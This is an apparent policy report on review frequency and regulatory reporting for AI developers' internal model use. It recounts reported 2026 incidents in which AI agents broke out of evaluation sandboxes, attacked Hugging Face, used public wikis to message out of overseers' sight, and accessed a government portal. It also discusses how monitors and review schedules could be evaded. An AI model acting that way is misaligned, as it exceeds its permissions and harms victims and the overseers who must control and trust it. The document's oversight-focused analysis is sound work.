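Medical researchers have a well-developed answer to a similar problem. A large clinical trial often has a data monitoring board, a group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the trial's sponsor. They examine the results while the trial is still running, and can recommend stopping it if the treatment is clearly harmful, clearly effective or very unlikely to work. Each look gives them another opportunity to mistake luck for a real effect. If a board tested for benefit five times at the usual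 5% level, a useless treatment would appear to work at some point in about 14% of trials. (Five independent sets of data would give 23%, but successive looks at one trial share much of their data.)

Statisticians correct for this by making each test stricter. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule gives a trial with five looks a significance threshold of about 1.6% at every look, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule makes it extremely hard to stop at the first look and sets a threshold of about 4% at the last, on the reasoning that early results are the least reliable. Gordon Lan and David DeMets later developed a method that distributes the 5% over the course of the trial, so the board can add or move a look without raising the overall chance of a false positive.

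Copying the arithmetic would work poorly for an AI company. To keep the annual chance of a false alarm at 5%, a weekly review would need a limit of about 0.1% per meeting. Only an extreme result would cross that limit, so reviewers would miss more real problems and take longer to detect others. A false alarm might pause a training run for a few days, whereas a missed problem could do far more damage. For a similar reason, trial boards commonly require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to declare a treatment effective.

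A second check is a better remedy than a stricter limit. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms, the weekly false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the annual chance of at least one falls from 93% to 23%. If it also dismisses 10% of the real problems, the average delay in the earlier example rises from 10.5 days to about 12, which seems acceptable. OpenAI's monitoring works roughly this way. Diario TI describes a first layer that uses little compute and is tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that produces false alarms, followed by automated checks that use more compute before an alert reaches a person. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the first layer did not flag, in case that layer consistently misses some kinds of problem.

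Trial boards have another habit worth copying, which is to look at all the data so far rather than only the newest batch. Suppose a company's agents usually make two attempts a week to get round a safeguard, and the rate rises to three. A week with three or more attempts happens by luck about one week in three at the old rate, so no single meeting would find it remarkable. Over 12 weeks, the total would be 36 instead of 24, which luck alone would produce only about 1% of the time. (Reviewers who checked the running total every week would then have to correct for repeated looks, as a trial board does.)

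The comparison with trials is limited because a trial tests one treatment that stays the same until the end. An AI company may change the model, its tools and its monitoring within those 12 weeks, so a rise in the total could have several causes. The company therefore has to reset its counts when the model changes.

### Where the time went in three incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July 2026. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, and told Hugging Face the same day. By then, Hugging Face had announced the breach, and OpenAI had asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found during an internal investigation and learned that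 Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

A weekly review could not reliably have stopped the attack once it was under way. The agents went from a foothold to control of several Hugging Face computing clusters in under 13 hours, and a review held every Monday would have met on the last day of the attack.

The weeks before the attack look different. The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists three occasions on which staff had seen something wrong:

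- Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to a cyber evaluation, and the people on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

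OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Six Mondays passed between the first of these dates and the attack. At a review on Monday 6 July, the day before the evaluations resumed, one group of people could have seen all three warnings together. They might still have let the work go ahead, as the people on call had done in June. But the delay was in putting information together, and a weekly review is well suited to shortening it.

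To catch the attack itself, OpenAI needed continuous monitoring, but its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on those evaluations. When the company later replayed the recorded activity through its improved system, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI says in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* that this would have given its responders time to intervene. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, after expanding the system in response to this attack, and has published no independent validation.

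On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past a network restriction. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring software flagged the activity after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued until about two and a half hours had passed, so most of the delay came after human review began. OpenAI's targets imply a limit of one hour. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* reports that an automatic shutdown failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds, but only after a person gives the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

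The longest delay with firm dates concerns Australia's Medicare portal. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to it on 18 June. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while analysing its models' activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. (Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.)

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the problem and another 30 to tell the government, 84 in total. A weekly Monday review would have met eight times in the first 54 days. If reviewers had an even chance of noticing the problem at each meeting, they would miss it all eight times in only one case out of 256. Weekly reviews would therefore probably have found it, but only if reviewers had the relevant records. A monthly report due at the end of August would have reached an outside body ten days before OpenAI told the government, and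 a rule to notify affected parties within a few days would have been much faster.

### When somebody already knows

OpenAI's agents were also using public wikis to exchange messages. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first test edits to 11 May. On 24 May the agents began posting on a dormant German wiki, where a moderator noticed them nine days later. The activity grew sharply from 16 June, stopped on 22 June and briefly returned at the start of July. Fortune (2026) later reported findings that pointed to activity before and after those dates, so it may have started earlier.

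Independent researchers made the incident public on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the company knew before the attack on Hugging Face. Part of the evidence is that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses looked at the wiki just before the activity stopped. This is circumstantial, and OpenAI has not published the date it first knew.

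If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI kept quiet for more than ten weeks, during which three month-end reports would have been due. More frequent internal reviews would have made no difference, since people in the company already knew. A monthly external report would have forced the company either to disclose the information or to omit it from a document that someone could later check.

An OpenAI statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* supports having such a report. The company said that AI developers lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that do not look like traditional security incidents. Staff who are unsure whether something counts as an incident can easily put off reporting it, but they have less reason to hesitate if a report is due anyway and the threshold for inclusion is low.

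AISI's incident was much shorter. The unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July, but the institute's security team didn't notice unusual data leaving a test system until the morning of Tuesday 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A Monday review might have caught the activity a day earlier, but only if somebody had read the weekend's records, and the exercise involved 122 runs.

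AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem after the fact. The institute concludes that dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Meetings held at any practical interval would be a poor substitute.

### Fixed dates or triggers?

The main advantage of a triggered review is that it happens when the risk changes. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, whether that is three days or three months after the last review. A weekly meeting, by contrast, could come six days after staff started using a new model. Triggers also save work during quiet periods and direct it towards large changes. Under the scheme from Delaney and colleagues, a change that undermines one part of a safety case requires a targeted update, while a change that undermines most of it requires a comprehensive one.

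Triggers still depend on somebody's judgement. Under the framework for disclosing misalignment that OpenAI introduced on 16 September, for example, any employee can flag a case, and investigators then assign it to a track. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Six business days is about half the average wait for a monthly report, and 12 is roughly equal to it.

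Complex cases have no fixed timetable. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of them. This leaves the most important cases without a deadline and gives OpenAI a reason to classify an embarrassing case as complex. Serious incidents take longer to investigate, and publishing details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker, but a monthly report could at least state that an investigation is open and when it began.

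Fixed dates also help outsiders interpret a lack of reported incidents. If a company reports only when something happens, an outsider who hears nothing can't tell whether all is well, nobody noticed a problem or somebody decided not to disclose it. A company that must report every month has to write "no incidents" if it has none to report, and can be held to that statement later. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often held them until it could collect several cases. A monthly report also groups cases together, but it limits how long the first one is delayed.

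The main weakness of a fixed schedule is that it's predictable. Anyone who wants to avoid attention can act just after a review, and a sufficiently capable model with access to the company's calendar could do the same. Unannounced reviews would deal with this, but if they came at completely random times and still averaged one a week, the average detection delay in the earlier example would rise from 10.5 days to 14, because some of the gaps would be long. Keeping the weekly meeting and adding an occasional surprise review avoids that increase.

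Triggers and fixed dates work better together than either does alone. Suppose that triggers bring four out of five dangerous changes to reviewers' attention immediately, and that each scheduled review has an even chance of catching any change the triggers missed. The average delay across all the changes is then about two days if the scheduled reviews are weekly and 27 days if they are quarterly. Good triggers make the interval matter less, but a company can't easily know how many changes its triggers miss, and a short interval limits the damage if they miss more than it thinks.

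The 2026 incidents suggest that events other than the arrival of a new model should also trigger a review. One is restarting work after a security compromise, a trigger that would have required a review before OpenAI's cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Another is a second unexplained alert from the same evaluation, even if staff have dismissed the first. A third should be giving agents internet access with their usual safeguards switched off, since AISI still permitted this after moving on from the models for which it had judged the risk acceptable.

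Companies also need to decide whether a triggered report changes the date of the next scheduled one. Delaney and colleagues count their three months from the last report. If a narrow update about one new tool counted as a report, it would restart the three months, and a company that sent one every ten weeks would never have to send a full report. Keeping the scheduled dates fixed prevents this, though it means an occasional report will be repetitive.

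## What must AI developers report to outsiders, and how often?

California lets developers decide most questions of timing. SB 53 requires reports on internal use every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing. New York and Illinois have passed laws that copy much of SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027, but both give the state some influence over the schedule. The European Union ties its main report to the sale of a model.

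None of them requires a monthly report on a research programme. The closest requirements are a monthly update that developers in California and Illinois must give to whistleblowers and, in Europe, an update every four weeks on unresolved incidents.

The state laws place their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents but need not report on internal use. A start-up with almost no revenue would therefore not have to send the states internal-use reports, even if it had raised billions of dollars and its models were highly capable.

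### California's confidential summaries

In California, the quarterly reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, describes each report as "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use".

The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows this duty. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. An agent that edits its own tests so that faulty code passes would rarely pose a risk that meets this definition.

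The term "summary" is even vaguer. SB 53 lists what a developer must publish when it launches a model, including the languages the model supports, but doesn't list what the internal-use summary must contain. The clause also covers "any assessment" without setting how many assessments a developer must carry out. A developer can't stop assessing altogether, because it must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages the risks of internal use. But if that framework required only one assessment a year, the developer could arguably send only one summary a year.

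The public sees none of these summaries. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised information, but the report only has to cover serious incidents. Outsiders have no right to find out whether a developer on the standard schedule sent the at least three summaries due during 2026.

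Developers must publish their frameworks, review them at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

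Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Violations include a missing summary, an unreported incident, a breach of the company's own framework, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters them more.

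SB 53 requires a large developer to give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, and to update anyone who does so every month on the investigation. The developer must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the employee has accused. The standard schedule for reporting to the state is also quarterly.

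### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 by signing an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

The quarterly summary is nearly the same as California's. However, under the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer that wants a different schedule must request it and the office must agree. The office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing covers only incident reports and reports from employees. New York also exempts the summaries from its public records law. (The exemption cites section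 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting slip, but a newspaper's lawyers might test it.)

New York also offers the most direct way to make monthly reports compulsory. The office can write rules to implement the act, and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. This gives it some basis for trying to require monthly reports, though a developer might argue that the power doesn't extend to changing a quarterly schedule.

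The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Illinois sets the same penalties and requires developers to send summaries to the state's emergency management agency every quarter, or on another schedule the agency agrees to. Its main addition is a requirement that frontier developers hire independent auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require this. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar requirement before passing RAISE, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

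From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to have an audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

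The audit tests compliance, so a developer that followed a weak framework could pass. It covers only the section of the act on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, not the section that sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The auditor would still examine how the framework deals with incidents.

A weekly review would matter most in the part of the audit that covers internal controls. The auditor has to assess those controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. A year of minutes from weekly meetings would be good evidence.

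The framework duty in Illinois also starts in 2028, but the clause on quarterly summaries has no delayed start date. Developers therefore appear to owe Illinois summaries from January 2027, a year before the state requires the framework behind them. This should cause few problems, because California already requires a framework.

### Attempts to override the states

The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws with an executive order, issued shortly before Hochul first signed RAISE in December 2025. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a court would have to block the law or Congress override it.

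The state laws allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can let a developer report incidents under a federal standard that is roughly as strict, though New York would still receive copies. This option covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to file the quarterly summaries unless Congress overrode that requirement. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they also required independent audits.

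### Europe's report before a sale

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is optional, and developers can show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later.

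A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before it puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks for far more than the American summaries, including:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail
- all evaluation results that bear on those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
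- an account of how the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models
- a high-level plan for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so

The samples let officials see some of what the model did, rather than relying only on the company's description. The six-month plan is unusual because a regulator learns about research before it happens, though the plan may go out of date long before the six months end.

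The Code requires signatories to update their reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with the same exceptions that OpenAI applies in its own six-monthly check. They must do so sooner if something seriously undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable. The reports are mostly confidential, with public summaries only where these would help people assess or reduce the risks.

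The main gap in reporting is internal use. The Code commits signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, but the Model Report is not due until the model is about to go on sale. A report sent just before Mythos Preview was announced could have described the preceding six weeks of internal use only after they had ended.

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than those in the United States. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

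### What companies have promised

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest voluntary equivalent to a periodic report. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, the company promises to publish one every three to six months and to get outside review in some circumstances. The reports are meant to explain how its models' capabilities, possible harms and safeguards fit together, and how much risk remains. Unlike California's summaries, the reports are public, with redactions.

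OpenAI's newest promise, its framework for disclosing misalignment, covers individual cases, not the overall level of risk. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 sets no schedule for outside reports. Instead, the company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with. Google DeepMind decides whether these conditions are met.

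On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still matter if the auditors reported regularly and outsiders could read their findings, but no reporting interval is known.

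A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable when a large developer includes it in its published framework, because all three state laws let the attorney general seek a penalty if the developer breaks that framework. A company that promised there to report to an independent body every month could face a $1 million penalty for missing one report.

This gives cautious companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of their legal frameworks. OpenAI already keeps its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet its legal duties, separate from its Preparedness Framework. A developer can also delete a promise from its legal framework if it publishes and justifies the change.

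### The schedules side by side

| Duty or promise | Recipient | Frequency | Content | Publicity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Confidential | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, incidents | Same office; a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Date, description, why it qualifies, any link to internal use | Confidential; anonymised annual report | Up to $1 million per violation |
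| New York, internal use (from 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or a schedule that the office accepts | As in California | Confidential | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York, incidents (from 2027) | Same office; a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | As in California | Confidential; anonymised annual report from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
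| Illinois, internal use (from 2027) | Emergency management agency | Every three months, or a schedule that the agency accepts | As in California | Confidential | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, incidents (from 2027) | Same agency and the attorney general; a suitable authority if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Date, description, why it qualifies | Confidential; anonymised annual report from 2029 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
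| Illinois, audit (from 2028) | The developer, then the state and the public | Every year | Compliance, deviations, internal controls | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code, Model Report | AI Office | Before sale; then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Full case that the risks are acceptable, with test results and plans | Mostly confidential | AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
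| EU Code, incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Timeline, harm, causes, corrective action | Mostly confidential | AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | The public | Every three to six months | Capabilities, threats, safeguards, overall risk | Public, with redactions | Voluntary |
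| OpenAI, misalignment cases | The public | Target of 6 or 12 business days; no timetable for complex cases | One case of misalignment | Public | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind | Governments | When a model poses a material risk that the company has not dealt with | Relevant information | No promise to publish | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Outside auditor and board committee | None known | Internal controls | None known | Voluntary |
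| Monthly report (hypothetical) | An outside body | Every month | Current risks, safeguards and changes | For the parties to agree | None, unless a law or framework requires it |

### How a monthly report would compare

A monthly report would reach the states three times as often as the standard summaries. A developer could start reporting monthly in California by writing a letter. In New York and Illinois, it would need the state's agreement, which a regulator would have little reason to refuse.

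Developers have a good reason not to adopt a monthly schedule voluntarily, however. A company that formally adopts one has 12 deadlines a year that it could miss in each state, instead of four, and writes three times as many documents in which a false statement could be illegal. Its lawyers would probably advise it to keep the quarterly schedule and send monthly reports informally. The ban on false statements would still apply to the informal reports, but the company could stop sending them whenever they became awkward. A regulator that wanted monthly reports could reduce this problem by accepting short ones.

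A monthly version of the EU's Model Report would waste safety staff's time on reformatting evaluations, most of which would be the same as the month before. The company could instead supplement the Model Report with a shorter monthly statement of whether any of the conditions that would defeat its argument had occurred. This would take a few pages in a quiet month. If the company failed to recognise that it owed an early update, the statement would give the AI Office notice much sooner than the six-monthly update.

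A monthly report would be more current than Anthropic's Risk Reports but probably less detailed. A company can produce a long public argument about overall risk a few times a year, but it would struggle to do so every month, and outside reviewers such as METR would struggle to keep up. A company could publish both, using the monthly reports to list changes and the longer report to reconsider whether the overall risk is still acceptable.

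An outsider writes the Illinois audit, so it can reveal problems that a company's own reports leave out. A company could send 12 reassuring monthly reports while its staff ignored the procedures described in them. An annual auditor might discover this, but up to a year late.

### Why incidents can't wait for the end of the month

If a company discovers incidents at random times and reports every 30 days, the wait between discovery and report is equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 days. The monthly report would then meet California's 15-day deadline half the time, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois one time in ten, and the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger one time in 30.

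The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by prolonging an internal investigation. A monthly report has no deadline tied to a particular incident, so a company could honestly leave out an event that its staff were still investigating.

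According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission expects providers to keep records continuously because signs of a coming incident are often scattered, and systems may overwrite them before a provider knows what happened. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

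The EU comes nearest to combining quick incident reports with regular ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The Commission published a template for them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). A company that wanted its monthly report to serve as the update would have to send it every four weeks, because a calendar month is usually longer than that.

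Incident rules also have a serious gap because they define incidents narrowly. The state laws cover theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone is injured or killed. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

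When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception category might apply, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise. The unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal seems even less likely to meet the definition. New York's 72-hour deadline was not in force, and it probably wouldn't have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian government. The state laws don't require a developer to notify the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

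A monthly report with a low threshold for inclusion could cover both events and the smaller warnings that preceded them. An event that met the legal definition of an incident would still need its own report within the deadline. The next monthly report could give the date of that filing and describe what the company had fixed since.

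## What would a monthly report contain, and could outsiders check it?

A monthly report needs to show outsiders which models the company is running, what has changed, what has gone wrong and why the company thinks it can carry on. No developer is known to publish one, but the EU's Model Report, Anthropic's Risk Reports and a few outside assessments already contain most of this information. The sample entries below come from the fictional company with 100 researchers, whose agents wrote a faulty data filter.

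### The contents, item by item

The report would start by listing every model in internal use that month. For each one, the company would say when staff first used it, who has access, which tools it can reach and which safety filters staff have switched off. Code names are enough. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it called three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, the models finished training between July and October, and Anthropic uses different names for them internally.

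Without this list, outsiders get an outdated picture. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had said that the company's models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The company would then list what it had changed, such as new tools and permissions, extra rounds of training, different monitoring, and any risk limit it had moved. The report should also include a running total of changes since the last full safety case, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. The fictional company would report that a new version had scored 71 on a test with a limit of 70, and that agents could no longer read the monitoring logs.

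For each incident or near miss, the most useful facts are the dates when it began, when somebody noticed it, and when the company told anyone affected. Readers can use these to calculate the detection delay without relying on the company's description. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) plots incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and one for what it did to hide this. If a company used the same two scales every month, readers could see much more easily whether incidents were getting worse.

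A monthly report would also need a fixed rule for what to count. California sued OpenAI after the summer's incidents, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in the lawsuit that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 cases showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that had published monthly counts under a fixed definition could compare its figure with the state's.

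The report should list failed safeguards separately, since a safeguard can fail without causing harm. In the fictional week, two engineers skipped the security team's approval, and a researcher approved 9,000 lines of code in 11 minutes. Each entry would describe the repair and name who tested it. Outsiders should be suspicious of an entry that is still open three reports later.

The section on residual risk has to make an argument that evidence could prove wrong. "The risk is low" is too vague, because almost nothing could disprove it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a better model for the wording. It concluded that AI agents inside the largest developers could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to shut down. New evidence could overturn either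 half of that conclusion. The fictional company might write that other agent-written filters could be removing similar data, and that staff had searched only half of the old logs.

The company would then report which work reviewers stopped, which they allowed to continue and on what conditions, and whether anyone senior overruled them.

The last item is a list of what the company left out, why it left out each thing, and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR included a similar table in its assessment of Anthropic, showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

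### Measures of automated research

Figures on automated research are the hardest to report well because the same number can support very different claims. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast. The researcher would then finish the same mix of work in 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, and so would work about 1.8 times as fast overall.

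Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, and every one showed researchers' output more than doubling. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Surveys are worse evidence. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave very little weight to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls.

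A monthly report should give raw figures for lines of merged code, agent-workdays, computing power used to run agents, and test scores for unreleased models, and it should define these measures the same way each month. If a company changes a definition, it should report figures under both the old and new definitions for a few months. It should not announce a new rate of progress every month, since METR's estimate had a wide range even with a year of recent scores.

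Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI, suggested another useful measure in a November 2026 post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself, such as when smiths use iron tools to make more iron, from "strong recursion", in which the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. He sees ample evidence of the weak kind at AI companies and almost none of the strong kind, and asks who specifies the well-specified tasks on which Anthropic's models are improving so quickly. OpenAI benefits if people find his distinction reassuring, but companies could easily report on it. Each month they could say how many new research projects a person thought of, how many an AI system proposed, and how many started without a person choosing them.

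### Who sees which part

Most items need more than one version. This division is a suggestion, since no standard exists:

| Item | Public | Regulator | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in internal use | Number of models; whether any is more capable than those on sale | Code names, dates, access and tools | Full test scores and training details |
| Changes | Types of change | Each change and who approved it | Technical records |
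| Automated research | A few measures with stable definitions | The same measures for each unreleased model | Methods that produced the speed-up |
| Incidents and near misses | Counts, dates and a short account of each case | Every case, including open investigations | Logs and transcripts |
| Safeguards that failed | Type of safeguard and time taken to repair it | Cause and repair plan | Working details of unrepaired weaknesses |
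| Residual risk | Conclusion, main argument and best counterargument | Full argument | Evidence that would help an attacker or a competitor |
| Decisions | Pauses, restarts and changed limits | Who decided, and who disagreed | Minutes of the weekly reviews |
| Omissions | Subject of each omission and the reason | Effect of each omission on the conclusions | None |

A description of an unrepaired weakness would help an attacker, so it belongs in the confidential annex until staff have fixed the weakness. After that, the company has much less reason to keep the description secret. Setting a date for moving such entries into the public version would keep them from staying confidential out of habit.

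Insiders are a second reason for an annex. Anyone who can read a list of failed safeguards, including the company's own AI agents, knows which ones to try first, so the annex should be kept on a system that agents can't read. Outside evaluators also gain inside access. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in July 2026, both worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

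Trade secrets cause the most argument. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see this material and publish their evidence and reasoning.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that the public needs as much of the underlying evidence as possible, not only an evaluator's verdict. Companies could then copy each other's safety practices, which, for legal and social reasons, they can rarely discuss in private. Outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from faster progress, could help set standards. Everyone could also see which evaluators do good work. Cotra accepts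 that there are limits, and says METR published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face attack but not its prompts or code.

A monthly risk report mostly needs information such as how often agents got round a safeguard and how long it took anyone to notice. Anthropic's concern about giving competitors a way to go faster is a poor reason to withhold this information, though it is a good reason to withhold what makes training more efficient.

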